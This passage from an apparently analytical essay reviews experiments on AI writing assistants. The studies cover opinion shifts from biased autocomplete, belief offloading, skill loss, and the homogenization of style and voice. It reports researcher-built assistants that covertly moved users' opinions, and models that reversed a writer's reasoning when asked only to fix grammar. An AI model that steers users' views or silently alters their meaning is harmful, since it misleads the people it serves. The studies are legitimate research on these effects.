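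Williams-Ceci and colleagues addressed that weakness in two newer experiments. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that in the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. Those who saw suggestions favoring testing ended up almost half a point closer to that view on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. Participants who instead read the AI's arguments as a list before writing moved less. Seeing an argument while writing a sentence apparently influences people's views more than its information alone would.

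In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, votes for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of those who wrote with the assistant moved toward the side its suggestions favored, while the opinions of those who wrote alone did not. Warning some participants about the bias before they wrote did not reduce the shift, nor did explaining it to others straight afterwards. As in the earlier experiment, most thought the suggestions were reasonable and balanced.

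Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not identify the cause. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have just written, infer what they think from reading it back, or recall the suggested arguments more easily when they take the survey. These explanations would call for different remedies. If the last one is right, a writer who listed arguments on both sides before seeing any suggestions might be better protected than one who read a warning.

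Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied how the influence happens during writing. They interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with an opinionated assistant, replaying each session as they talked. Suggestions appeared whenever someone paused for about two seconds, often before the person had finished forming a thought. Writers then considered whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of working out their own view. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of criticisms because they "weren't wrong". Even rejected suggestions could set the topic, since some people argued against them in their text.

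The people interviewed still felt in control, because they could refuse or change anything. One noticed that the text had moved away from a neutral starting position, but was content because it was always possible to take the words back. But they could not choose which ideas the assistant suggested. Bhat and colleagues analyzed 1,291 sessions from Jakesch and colleagues' experiment and found that the topics of the suggestions carried over into the finished posts. In the postcard study, feeling in control went with a stronger sense of authorship. Here, people felt in control even though their writing had changed direction in ways they had not planned, so an assistant can make people feel in control without protecting their opinions.

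All these assistants were biased by design, which limits what we can conclude from the experiments about everyday use. An ordinary assistant that drafts an argument for a position the user has already stated gives the user less to react to. Bhat and colleagues reply, correctly, that any assistant has to choose some examples and framings over others, but the size of the effect with an ordinary assistant is unknown. Participants were also surveyed soon after writing, and nobody knows whether the shifts in opinion last for weeks or grow with repeated use.

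### Belief offloading

In *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt set out three conditions for saying that someone has handed over a belief. The AI's output must be a real cause of the belief, the person must reason with the belief or act on it, and the belief must last, guiding what the person thinks and does in other situations. They add that a person can meet these conditions by degrees, and that the first two may be enough.

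In their example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, and it suggests Waitrose, an upmarket chain. The newcomer keeps shopping there and gradually comes to be seen as "posh", although their own values might have led them to a cheaper store. Someone who asks for a nearby store with good prices and quality sets the standards themselves and offloads only the search.

A student who asks an assistant which side of a debate to take may write every sentence of the essay and still hold the assistant's view a year later, whereas the tenant can have an assistant write a whole letter without taking any belief from it. About 30 percent of the participants in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' first experiment accepted no suggested words, and the shift in opinion appeared among them too. The share of a text that an assistant wrote is therefore a poor measure of the assistant's influence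 on the writer's beliefs.

By these conditions, the autocomplete experiments show the beginning of belief offloading. Random assignment shows that the suggestions caused the shift, but a survey answer is a very small action, and the experiments did not test whether the new opinion lasted. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt define belief offloading but report no experiment of their own.

They also argue that belief offloading differs from learning something from another person, because an AI generates and frames a claim instead of passing on a belief that someone holds. This contrast seems overstated, since teachers and newspapers also select and frame claims, and nobody could form all their beliefs alone. A better reason for concern is that a suggestion that completes a writer's sentence is much easier to mistake for the writer's own thought than a newspaper article, which readers know is someone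 else's opinion.

### When low ownership does harm

Low ownership scores do not by themselves show that an assistant has harmed anyone. In *From Use to Oversight* (2026), another study of AI writing assistants, some participants took ownership to mean that the text reflected their own ideas, and others that they had done the writing. The tenant owns the letter only by the first definition. A low rating may just reflect who typed the words, and the ownership answers in Kosmyna and colleagues' essay study have the same ambiguity.

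People also choose which AI-assisted work to disown. Wei and colleagues asked respondents to describe one recent AI-assisted task that felt like their own and one that did not. The disowned tasks were more often routine emails, lookups and formatting, and one respondent said they would rather not have had to do such a task at all. Sixty-three percent of respondents were certain they could have done the disowned task without AI, compared with 42 percent for the task that felt like theirs. Some of the work they felt closest to, such as illustrating a children's book they had written, would have been impossible for them alone. The percentages are rough because only 52 people completed the survey, most of them heavy AI users recruited through the researchers' own networks. Still, the responses show that disowning a text can be a reasonable choice. If the letter gets the heating repaired, the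 tenant has probably lost nothing by not feeling like its author.

The son's case is different because a eulogy is partly meant to say what he feels. If the words seem foreign to him, the eulogy has partly failed, even if every sentence is true and the mourners are moved. None of these experiments involved anything like a eulogy. The postcards came closest because they were personal messages to a friend, but they described an imaginary trip.

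The son's feeling that a draft is not his may also be useful. Several of Wei and colleagues' respondents said that a bad AI draft had shown them what they did not want to say, and that they felt more ownership of what they then wrote. If an assistant imitated the son's style well enough, he might not feel that discomfort and so have no reason to rewrite. He would also be less likely to notice if the draft described warmth that his father never showed.

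The student faces the opposite risk, since someone who adopts a suggested thesis and argues for it in their own words may feel entirely like the author. The assistant would not discover the problem by asking whether the essay feels like the student's own work, but it might if it asked early enough what the student thought before seeing any suggestions.

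## Experiments that take the assistant away

A student can feel like the author of an essay, and agree with every word of it, without being any better prepared to write the next one. To measure skill, researchers have to see what people can do without the assistant. In the usual experiment, they randomly assign people to practise a task with or without an assistant, then give everyone similar tasks to do alone. Unaided performance can suffer even while assisted work improves. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) warns against mistaking better assisted work for learning, since a better essay written with AI may only mean that the writer had a better tool.

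The people without an assistant have been practising too, so AI users who score lower at the end may just have improved less rather than become worse. Taking the assistant away can also unsettle people for reasons that have little to do with skill. In *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-Efficacy* (2026), a small pilot study with Korean undergraduates, students who had been writing with AI reported anxiety when the researchers reduced the help.

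### Fractions and reading questions

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments of this kind with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given it the solutions, so typing "answer?" was enough to get one. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on how many they got right. The other two experiments followed the same plan.

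| Test without AI | Solved, after using AI | Solved, no AI before | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, no AI before | Cohen's d for solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% | 0.45 |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% | 0.20 |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% | 0.42 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores are spread. Dividing by the spread lets researchers compare tests that use different scales. In the first experiment, the averages were 17 percentage points apart and the standard deviation was about 38 points, so d was about 0.45. By a common rule of thumb, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, but effects in education are usually smaller than that suggests. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative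 AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) cites a review of 747 randomized trials in which the median was 0.10. Cohen's d doesn't measure how long an effect lasts, and Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after a session of about 15 minutes.

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. To exclude people who could not do basic fractions, Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. People with the assistant could pass this check by copying its answers. This check and an attention test removed 43 of the 163 people working alone but only 6 of the 191 with AI, so the AI group kept weak solvers of the kind the other group lost. That could account for the whole gap. If none of the excluded people would have solved a single test problem, including them would leave both groups at about 55 percent.

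Liu and colleagues corrected this problem in their second experiment, with 667 people. Everyone first did three easy fraction problems without help, and the researchers dropped those who got none right, which removed similar shares of both groups. This time, people working alone also had a sidebar of worked examples they had already seen, which they lost before the test. The gap shrank to six points, or about one fewer problem solved for every five or six people. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in how often people skipped problems could easily be. Among people who had solved all three pretest problems, those who had used AI still did worse, scoring 78 percent against 85 percent for those who had worked alone.

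The reading experiment came closer to what a student does for an essay. Its 201 participants read pairs of short texts that disagreed, for example about whether esports are sports, and chose how the author of one would respond to the other. Those who had used AI solved fewer problems and skipped significantly more. Any answer given in under five seconds counted as a skip. But participants only picked one of four answers, and none of the three experiments had a writing task.

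Part of the drop may have come from people being unwilling, rather than unable, to solve the problems. Liu and colleagues scored a skipped fraction problem as wrong, and in both fraction experiments the gap in skipping was about half as large as the gap in solving. Participants who had just watched a chatbot do the sums, and would be paid the same either way, had little reason to start doing them by hand. The researchers suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes working alone feel harder, but they did not test this explanation.

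### Taking answers and asking for hints

At the end of the second fraction experiment, 61 percent of the people with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. That group solved 65 percent of the test problems. Another 27 percent had asked for hints or clarification, and they solved 76 percent, about the same as people who had never had the assistant. They also skipped fewer problems than the group that had mainly gotten answers.

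Participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for hints may have been more interested in fractions, or more willing to work, from the start. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that an assistant can avoid the harm by giving hints. The groups had done about equally well on the pretest, but its three easy problems are a poor measure of how hard someone will try on a difficult one.

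The 12 percent who said they had not used the assistant solved 89 percent of the test problems, compared with 77 percent for the people who never had one, though both groups had practised in much the same way. The assistant can hardly have caused that difference, since most of the 12 percent never sent it a message. They were probably better at fractions or keener on them to begin with, and the same could be true of the people who asked for hints. To find out what hints do, researchers have to assign them at random, as they have in trials of tutoring versions of an assistant.

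### Practising cover letters

When researchers tested writing itself, practice with AI helped. In *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), 2,238 people tried to improve a badly written cover letter and then had a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as "less is more". Some then practised on another letter with an AI tool that instantly rewrote it according to the principles, others practised on the same letter without the tool, and the rest did not practise. Finally, everyone had seven minutes to rewrite a new letter without AI.

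People who had practised with the tool wrote better letters than people who had practised alone (d = 0.38), and the next day the advantage was 0.41. They had also worked less during practice, typing only about a quarter as many keystrokes. When the researchers described the experiment to 150 other people, 65 percent thought that practising alone would teach people more.

The likely reason, based on a further experiment with 2,003 people, is that reading one good example was enough to improve people's writing. Some participants did not practise and only looked at a letter that AI had rewritten. They later wrote as well as the people who had used the tool, and better than those who had practised alone.

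Lira and colleagues also compared the tool with 49 professional editors, who averaged 25 years' experience and sent each participant a revised letter with comments. People who had practised with AI scored slightly higher on the later test than those who had received an editor's feedback (d = 0.20). The researchers found that the tool's revisions followed the five principles more closely than the editors' did. But other people who compared pairs of test letters and chose which applicant to interview showed no preference between the two groups.

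That result points to a limit of the scoring. GPT-4o graded the letters on how well they followed the five principles. Its grades agreed fairly well with those of two human raters, but following the principles is a narrower skill than writing a persuasive letter. In the main experiment, readers chose letters 54 percent of the time when the writer had practised with AI and 50 percent when the writer had practised alone, which is a real but modest gain. Participants also always started from a letter someone else had written, so they practised arranging and phrasing but hardly had to decide what to say.

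Practising alone was also a weak alternative. People did it for about four minutes, and a day later they wrote no better than people who had not practised at all. The experiment shows that an AI example teaches more than a few minutes of unguided rewriting, but not that AI beats the months of writing, feedback and revision in a good course.

### Writing an essay again a week later

Contractor and Reyes tested a task much closer to coursework. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as CRISPR gene editing, and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen group could use any AI tool, and about two-thirds of that group did. Around a week later, everyone answered a new essay question on the same subject without AI.

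The students who had been free to use AI now wrote more clearly, by 0.30 standard deviations, and kept closer to the question, by 0.26. They also scored five percentage points higher on a knowledge test. The evidence that they wrote better is weaker than the evidence that they knew more, because graders scored five qualities of the writing and found significant differences only in clarity and relevance. The difference in overall quality, 0.20 standard deviations, could be due to chance. During the first session, students with access to AI had spent less time producing text and more time reading and searching, which may be why they remembered more about the subject.

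About a third of the students who used AI had it do the work for them. Their first essays were 0.54 standard deviations better than those of students without AI, but a week later the difference was 0.02. Students who had mostly asked the chatbot to explain things kept an advantage on the knowledge test, and perhaps a small one in their essays. As with the hints, the students chose how to use the tool, so these comparisons cannot show that one way of using it caused the better result.

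The students who had AI do the work most resemble a student who pastes in an essay question and hands in the reply. A week later, they wrote about as well as students who had written the first essay themselves, so turning in a better first essay had apparently neither helped nor hurt their own writing. But the group probably had only a couple of dozen students, so the experiment could have missed a moderate loss, and it covered only one assignment.

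*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a study by Wu and colleagues in which AI improved people's Facebook posts, performance reviews and welcoming emails. The improvement did not carry over to the next task, which people did without AI.

### Better essays without more knowledge

*Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (Fan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) compared four kinds of support for 117 university students who were writing in English as a second language. The students spent two hours reading about AI and teaching methods and writing an essay on education in 2035, then had an hour to revise it. For the revision, 35 could consult ChatGPT, 25 could chat with an expert in academic writing, 27 had software that checked their drafts, and 30 had no extra help.

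Essays in the ChatGPT group improved by about two points more than those in each of the other groups, including the one with the human expert. But all four groups learned the same amount about the subject, as measured by a ten-question test. They also did equally well on a second test, about AI in healthcare, which measured whether they could apply their knowledge to a related field.

So an assistant can raise the mark on an essay without teaching the student more about its subject. The students who used ChatGPT learned no less than the others, so the experiment does not show that it got in the way of learning. They had also finished two hours of reading and writing before they got help, so help in the final hour could change little about what they learned. No one wrote a new essay without help afterwards, so the experiment did not measure unaided writing.

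The researchers had set ChatGPT to give advice rather than write the essay, but they noticed some students copying its example sentences to satisfy the marking scheme. They warn of "metacognitive laziness", meaning that learners leave the planning and checking of their own work to AI. They inferred this from records of what students clicked and typed, which showed the ChatGPT group going back and forth between the chatbot and the draft. They acknowledge that they had no established measure of it. Students who repeatedly consult a chatbot could be avoiding thought, or they could be revising sensibly in a foreign language.

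### When an example can replace practice

The results for programming are less encouraging than those for cover letters. Shen and Tamkin gave 52 software developers two tasks that required an unfamiliar set of programming tools. On a quiz immediately afterwards, those who had an AI assistant averaged 50 percent and those who didn't averaged 67 percent (d = 0.74). The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks. The developers without AI made more errors and had to fix them, and the gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about finding faults in code. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, notes in its summary of the experiment that a quiz taken a few minutes later may not predict long-term skill.

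The results differ partly because only some finished work reveals how it was done. A reader can see that a good cover letter has short paragraphs and puts the important points first. But someone who asks a chatbot for (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5 and gets 11/20 can't see from the answer how to add or multiply fractions. For this reason, Lira and colleagues doubt that their findings would hold for mathematics or programming.

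How much learning an assistant prevents also depends on how much people would have learned without it. In the fraction experiments, people working alone solved about a dozen problems and saw the right answer whenever they made a mistake, which is useful practice. The developers working alone had to find out why their code failed. People who rewrote a cover letter alone learned very little from it, so those who let AI do it lost almost nothing.

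*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, fits this account. People who put more effort into solving the puzzles themselves improved more by the final test, which they took without AI. How often they asked for AI help made no difference once the researchers controlled for effort and initial ability. Participants chose how hard to work, so this is a correlation, but it suggests that the number of requests matters less than whether the help replaces a person's own attempt.

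Contractor and Reyes compared their results with 22 estimates from 13 other randomized experiments on learning with AI. On average, AI raised later scores by 0.18 standard deviations. The estimates varied widely, and the negative ones often came from experiments in which the AI could do the practice for the learner. The average combines results from ordinary chatbots and systems built for teaching, so it is a poor guide to what happens when someone simply asks an AI to write something for them.

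The timing of the tests may matter too. Both Liu and colleagues and Shen and Tamkin found harm when they tested people within minutes. In the cover-letter and essay experiments, tests a day or a week later showed benefits or no difference. Nobody has shown whether the harm to fraction-solving would last until the next morning, or whether the cover-letter writers would keep their advantage for a month.

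An essay involves both kinds of skill. A student who reads an assistant's draft closely may pick up clearer sentences and a better order of paragraphs, since these are visible on the page. The draft does not show which theses a writer might have rejected, or why one piece of evidence was stronger than another. Finding and testing an argument is probably more like working out a fraction, and a student who always receives a finished argument misses the practice. This is a reasonable inference from the experiments, but none tested it directly. Learning from a draft also depends on having some idea of what to look for, which the cover-letter writers had because they had just taken a lesson.

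The tenant, who has little need of such practice, may even learn from the draft how to set out a complaint.

### Skills people already have

None of these experiments shows that adults who already wrote well permanently lost some of that skill. To look for such a loss, researchers would have to test experienced writers, randomly assign some of them to use an assistant for several months, and then retest everyone without it. The experiments with cover letters and essays were too short, and the participants were mostly being taught something new.

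Longer studies exist in other fields. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), which reviews research on what people can do after using AI, cites a study of colonoscopy at several medical centres. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of unassisted examinations before AI was introduced and 22.4 percent afterwards. The drop deserves attention because these were trained doctors using an established skill. But the study only compared two periods, and other changes, such as a different mix of patients, could have contributed. The review also cites an experiment by Karny and colleagues in which AI helped people while they used it and the researchers detected no later decline in skill.

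The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years* reports on 30 months of records for schoolchildren in a county in central China. Pupils who used AI got better homework marks, but their exam scores fell by up to 24 percent, and the full gap in entrance exams appeared only after about two years. If AI caused the fall, experiments that last an afternoon or a week would miss most of the damage. But the pupils reported their own use of AI and nobody assigned it at random, so those who relied on it may have differed in other ways. All the pupils were also still learning the skills being tested.

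The columnist's skill took years to build, and how much of it an assistant could erode probably depends on which tasks the assistant takes over. A columnist who sends it finished articles for correction still practises finding an argument and writing sentences every week. One who began each article from the assistant's draft would practise both much less, but nobody has yet measured what that does to an experienced writer.

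## Comparisons of texts written with and without AI

An AI assistant could make a columnist's work sound like everyone else's, or change what a column argues, without harming the columnist's skill or memory. Tests of the writer would miss both problems, so some researchers study the texts instead. They compare many people's texts with one another to look for homogenization, and compare drafts with their revisions to see whether the meaning has changed.

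### How researchers measure likeness

One common measure takes the texts on a topic in pairs, scores how similar each pair is, and averages the scores. For a single essay d in a collection of n essays, the formula is:

hom(d) = (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ sim(d, d′)

The sum runs over all the other essays d′. An essay that scores 0.2 against one essay and 0.4 against another averages 0.3. Averaging again over all the essays gives a score for the whole collection.

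Researchers also have to choose how to score the similarity of two texts. One method, Rouge-L, measures the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both. Another uses embeddings, lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a language model assigns to texts. Texts with similar content usually get similar lists. Researchers treat each list as a direction in space and calculate the cosine similarity of the two directions, which is 1 when they are the same and falls as the angle between them grows.

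Jensen-Shannon divergence compares how often each word occurs in two texts. If P and Q are the two sets of word frequencies and M is their average, the formula is:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ p log₂(p / m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q / m)

Suppose one complaint about a flat uses only the words "cold" and "damp", equally often, and another uses only "cold" and "dark", also equally often. The frequencies of "cold", "damp" and "dark" are P = (1/2, 1/2, 0) in the first text and Q = (1/2, 0, 1/2) in the second, so their average is M = (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). "Cold" adds nothing because it is equally common in both texts. "Damp" makes up half of the first text but a quarter of the average, so the first sum is 1/2 × log₂ 2 = 0.5. "Dark" gives the same result for the second text, so the average of the two sums is 0.5 bits. The result can range from 0, for texts with identical word frequencies, to 1, for texts with no words in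 common.

All these measures can mislead. Word counts ignore order, so the divergence between "the landlord owes the tenant" and "the tenant owes the landlord" is zero. Embeddings respond to order, but Ghods, Liu and colleagues warn in *Evidence Against LLM Homogenization in Creative Writing* that embeddings mix meaning with style. Changing "may have misled" to "misled" would barely affect a long column's score on any of these measures, though the change might matter more to the minister than everything else in the column.

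### Better stories that are more alike

In an early experiment, reported in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023), Padmakumar and He hired 38 freelance writers to write short argumentative essays on ten topics. They wrote 100 essays alone, 100 with suggestions from GPT-3 and 100 with suggestions from InstructGPT. GPT-3 was a base model, trained only to continue text. OpenAI had trained InstructGPT further on people's judgments of its answers, as developers now do with chatbots.

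| Measure | Alone | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of the essays' key points (Rouge-L) | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Distinct key points, as a share of all key points | 79.2% | 77.9% | 73.8% |
| Distinct five-word phrases, as a share of all such phrases | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

Only the essays written with InstructGPT were significantly more alike than those people wrote alone. Each model supplied about a third of the text, so the amount of AI text cannot explain why only InstructGPT had this effect. The sentences people wrote themselves were as varied as those in essays written without AI, so the writers were not picking up the model's style. The essays were more alike because InstructGPT suggested similar text to different people, probably because training on human judgments had narrowed the range of its suggestions. The effect was small, and each group wrote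 ten essays per topic.

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, found that AI help can improve each text while making the collection less varied. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some wrote alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and others could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered AI. Stories by people who could get five ideas scored 8.1 percent higher for novelty than stories written alone, and 9.0 percent higher for usefulness, which included how likely a publisher would be to develop the story into a book. Writers who scored lowest on a separate creativity test gained the most, and those who scored highest gained almost nothing.

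Stories by people with access to AI were also more similar to the average of the other stories in their group. On a 100-point scale, similarity was 0.87 points higher for people offered one idea and 0.72 points higher for people offered five. These differences are noticeable but not drastic, at roughly a tenth of the range of scores among stories by people working alone. Offering five ideas instead of one preserved little extra variety, perhaps because all five came from the same model.

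Doshi and Hauser assigned access to the AI at random, so the AI very likely caused the loss of variety. They compare it to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better but the collection as a whole gets worse. Whether this loss would justify interfering with a writer who is happy with their own story is a separate, ethical question.

### Essays that take no side

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) studied whether people's essays still took a position when AI helped write them. They asked 100 people in the United States to write about whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 55 participants to write with access to a GPT-4o-mini chatbot, which participants could use however they liked, and the other 45 to write without it.

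Of the 55 people with access to the chatbot, the researchers classed 28 as light users and 27 as heavy users. The light users said that it had generated less than 40 percent of their text, and their chat records supported this. Twelve of the 55 had refused to have it generate any of the essay.

GPT-4o then classified each essay as for the claim, against it or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9 percent higher, in relative terms, among heavy users than among people without access. For example, if 30 percent of the essays had been neutral without AI, about 51 percent would have been neutral with heavy use.

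Heavy users also felt that their essays were much less in their own voice and somewhat less creative. Yet they were about as satisfied as people who worked alone and reported about as much struggle, although the groups were too small to rule out a modest difference. Their essays contained half as many pronouns and drew more on statistics and expert opinion. Their essays also formed a tight cluster away from everyone else's in a map of the essays' embeddings. Light users' essays resembled those of people without access to AI, and both groups felt about equally strongly that their essays were in their own voice.

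Abdulhai and colleagues randomly assigned access to AI, but participants chose how heavily to use it. The experiment therefore does not establish their claim that the neutral essays resulted from extensive AI use. People with no firm view about money and happiness may have been more likely to have AI write the essay, and they might have written a neutral one anyway.

Comparing all 55 people who had access to the chatbot with all 45 who did not would avoid this problem. If the chatbot caused the neutrality, a larger share of the 55 should have written neutral essays, though the difference would be smaller than for heavy users alone. If undecided people were just more likely to use the chatbot heavily, there should have been fewer of them among the light users, and the share of neutral essays should have been about the same in both groups.

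The finding about voice is easier to accept, because an essay that a chatbot mostly wrote will probably sound less like the person who asked for it.

In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, AI paragraphs made writers seem more extreme. The two results may be compatible, because the AI in that experiment was always given the writer's opinion in some form. A chatbot given only a question has no opinion to express and may well present both sides. If so, a student who pastes in an essay question will tend to get a balanced essay, while a columnist who supplies a position will tend to get a more forceful version of it.

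### Revising a finished draft

Abdulhai and colleagues also examined what happens when a model only revises a draft that a person wrote. They used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised the essay after receiving an expert's comments. The researchers gave the same first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

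The students mostly made small changes that moved their essays in different directions, while the models made larger changes that moved the essays in a common direction. On a measure of how much word frequencies changed during revision, most students' essays scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude's general revisions averaged 0.476, and the other models' changed word frequencies more. (The paper calls these scores both divergences and distances. Because a Jensen-Shannon distance is the square root of the divergence, the scores are best compared with one another and not with the 0.5 bits in the example above.) In general revisions, the models also cut pronouns by 40 to 60 percent and added both positive and negative emotional words.

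A larger change is not necessarily a worse one, since a student may have ignored good advice that a model followed. Requests for light editing are a better test, because a large change is clearly wrong in that case. The researchers report large changes even for what they call minimal edits, but their instruction for these was to "rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which invites large changes. All three models averaged at least 0.57 under this instruction, well above Claude's score when it was simply told to revise. These results are very weak evidence about requests for light editing.

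The researchers' instruction to "Revise this essay for grammar" was much closer to what a columnist might ask, but here too a model sometimes changed the meaning. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude reversed the student's reasoning by writing that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", yet kept the conclusion that America was not ready, without the "perhaps". It also added a point about production costs.

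Such errors are serious, but they are limited evidence about everyday proofreading because, in the main analysis, the models received the expert's comments along with the request. Those comments could concern claims and evidence as well as wording, so a model that acted on them would change more than grammar. When the researchers left the comments out, the essays' embeddings shifted by 0.010 to 0.013 on average. With the comments, they shifted about three times as much, by 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini. Someone who sends an article and asks only for grammar corrections is more likely to get the smaller change.

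Abdulhai and colleagues give selected examples of models altering conclusions, so how often this happens is unknown. The three models were also small, cheap versions, and larger or newer ones may make fewer such mistakes.

### Style and the writer's voice

Models can change how a person sounds even when they leave the argument alone. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2026) used GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro to polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts from before ChatGPT. It then measured how much the texts differed from one another in complexity, using the variance of a writing complexity score.

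Across the study, rewriting reduced this variance by 21 to 50 percent. When models were asked to correct only syntax and grammar, variance still fell by 18 to 25 percent in five of the six combinations of model and text type, but it rose in the sixth, Llama's corrections to abstracts. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because correcting unusual grammar makes texts more regular.

Sourati and colleagues conclude that the models preserved meaning, since 87 percent of the rewritten texts had a similarity above 0.95 to the originals. This seems to conflict with Abdulhai and colleagues' findings, but a score of 0.95 is weaker evidence of preserved meaning than it sounds. In Doshi and Hauser's study, which also used an OpenAI embedding, stories by people working alone had an average similarity of about 0.83 to AI ideas on the same topic that the writers had never seen. A rewrite can also keep almost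 all of an essay's content but reverse one crucial sentence. Sourati's and Abdulhai's teams could both be right if models usually preserve a text's topic but occasionally change its claims.

The loss of variety also hid information about the writers. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories, to guess traits such as a writer's age group, gender or politics. After AI rewriting, accuracy fell by about six percentage points on average, and for age group it was barely better than chance. The classifiers more often erred by taking writers to be older, male or Democrats. The researchers acknowledge that losing some of these signals could protect people from surveillance or discrimination. But it is a loss for a writer who wants to sound like a particular person, as the son does in a eulogy.

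A user could ask the assistant to preserve their voice. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) tested such a request on 300 personal stories. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote the stories under three instructions: improve the story while preserving its meaning, simply rewrite it, and improve it "while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone".

When asked simply to improve the stories, all three models changed 13 features of style in the same direction. On average, contractions fell by 31 percent and first-person pronouns by 9 percent, while commas rose by 67 percent. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26 to 72 percent. Words such as "because" became rarer, and phrases such as "looking back" became more common. A program that tried to match each rewritten story to its original by style succeeded for 14.3 percent of GPT-5.4's versions,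 but for less than 2 percent of Claude's and Gemini's.

Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average change by only 32 percent. It was fairly effective at stopping them from adding emotional words and longer words, but much less effective at stopping them from removing first-person pronouns. It almost eliminated the loss of clauses describing actions and perceptions, which matter in a story about a person's life.

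The models had still been told to improve the stories, so some changes were to be expected. Van Nuenen did not test a request to correct only mistakes, or compare the models with human editors. He also measured voice by countable features and did not ask the writers or their friends whether the stories still sounded right. Even so, the study gives the son a reason to check a polished eulogy against his notes, especially where he wrote "I" or explained why something happened.

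### Texts from outside the laboratory

In ordinary use, people reject suggestions, edit drafts and often write without AI, so the overall effect could be smaller than in these tests. Sourati and colleagues looked for an effect in about 780,000 Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts, the earliest from 2018. The variance in the texts' complexity declined in all three collections after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

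They then tested whether the share of apparently AI-written texts in earlier months helped to predict later variance. It did for the stories and abstracts but not for the news articles. This does not prove that AI caused the changes in variance, and something else probably contributed. The abstracts had been growing more alike before ChatGPT, and the only sudden drop in variance came in the news articles, where the test found no such link.

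*Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) compares traces of authors' native languages in research abstracts from before and after the spread of language models. These traces weakened more when a model rewrote the abstracts than they had between the two periods. The researchers call the rewriting result an upper bound, because real authors use AI selectively and do not all run whole abstracts through the same model.

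Abdulhai and colleagues looked for changes in judgment as well as style in reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a large AI conference that forbids AI-generated reviews. A detection tool classed about 21 percent of the reviews for 2026 as AI-generated. They selected 9,000 papers that had one human review and one AI review. Scores in the AI reviews averaged 0.3 points higher (4.43 against 4.13 on a scale up to 10), although the paper's abstract describes the difference as a full point.

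The reviews also praised and criticized different things. Human reviewers more often commented on clarity and relevance, while AI reviews more often mentioned reproducibility and whether a method would work at a larger scale. Both kinds of review covered the same papers, so differences between papers cannot explain this. But reviewers who broke the rule may differ from their colleagues in available time or expertise. Conference reviewers are supposed to give their own judgment, so a review whose priorities came from a chatbot is a more serious problem than one with borrowed phrasing.

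### Drift toward Western style

Homogenization affects some writers more than others, because models draw on some ways of writing more than others. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write in English about a favorite food, public figure and festival, and to email a boss asking for two weeks' leave. A randomly chosen group in each country saw short suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

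The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. To find out which group's writing had changed, the researchers compared texts written with AI in one country with texts written without it in the other. AI moved Indians' writing toward Americans' natural style (d = 0.22) more than it moved Americans' writing toward Indians' (d = 0.12). Both effects are small, and the statistical tests overstate their certainty because the main comparison treated almost 7,000 pairs of texts from only 118 people as separate observations.

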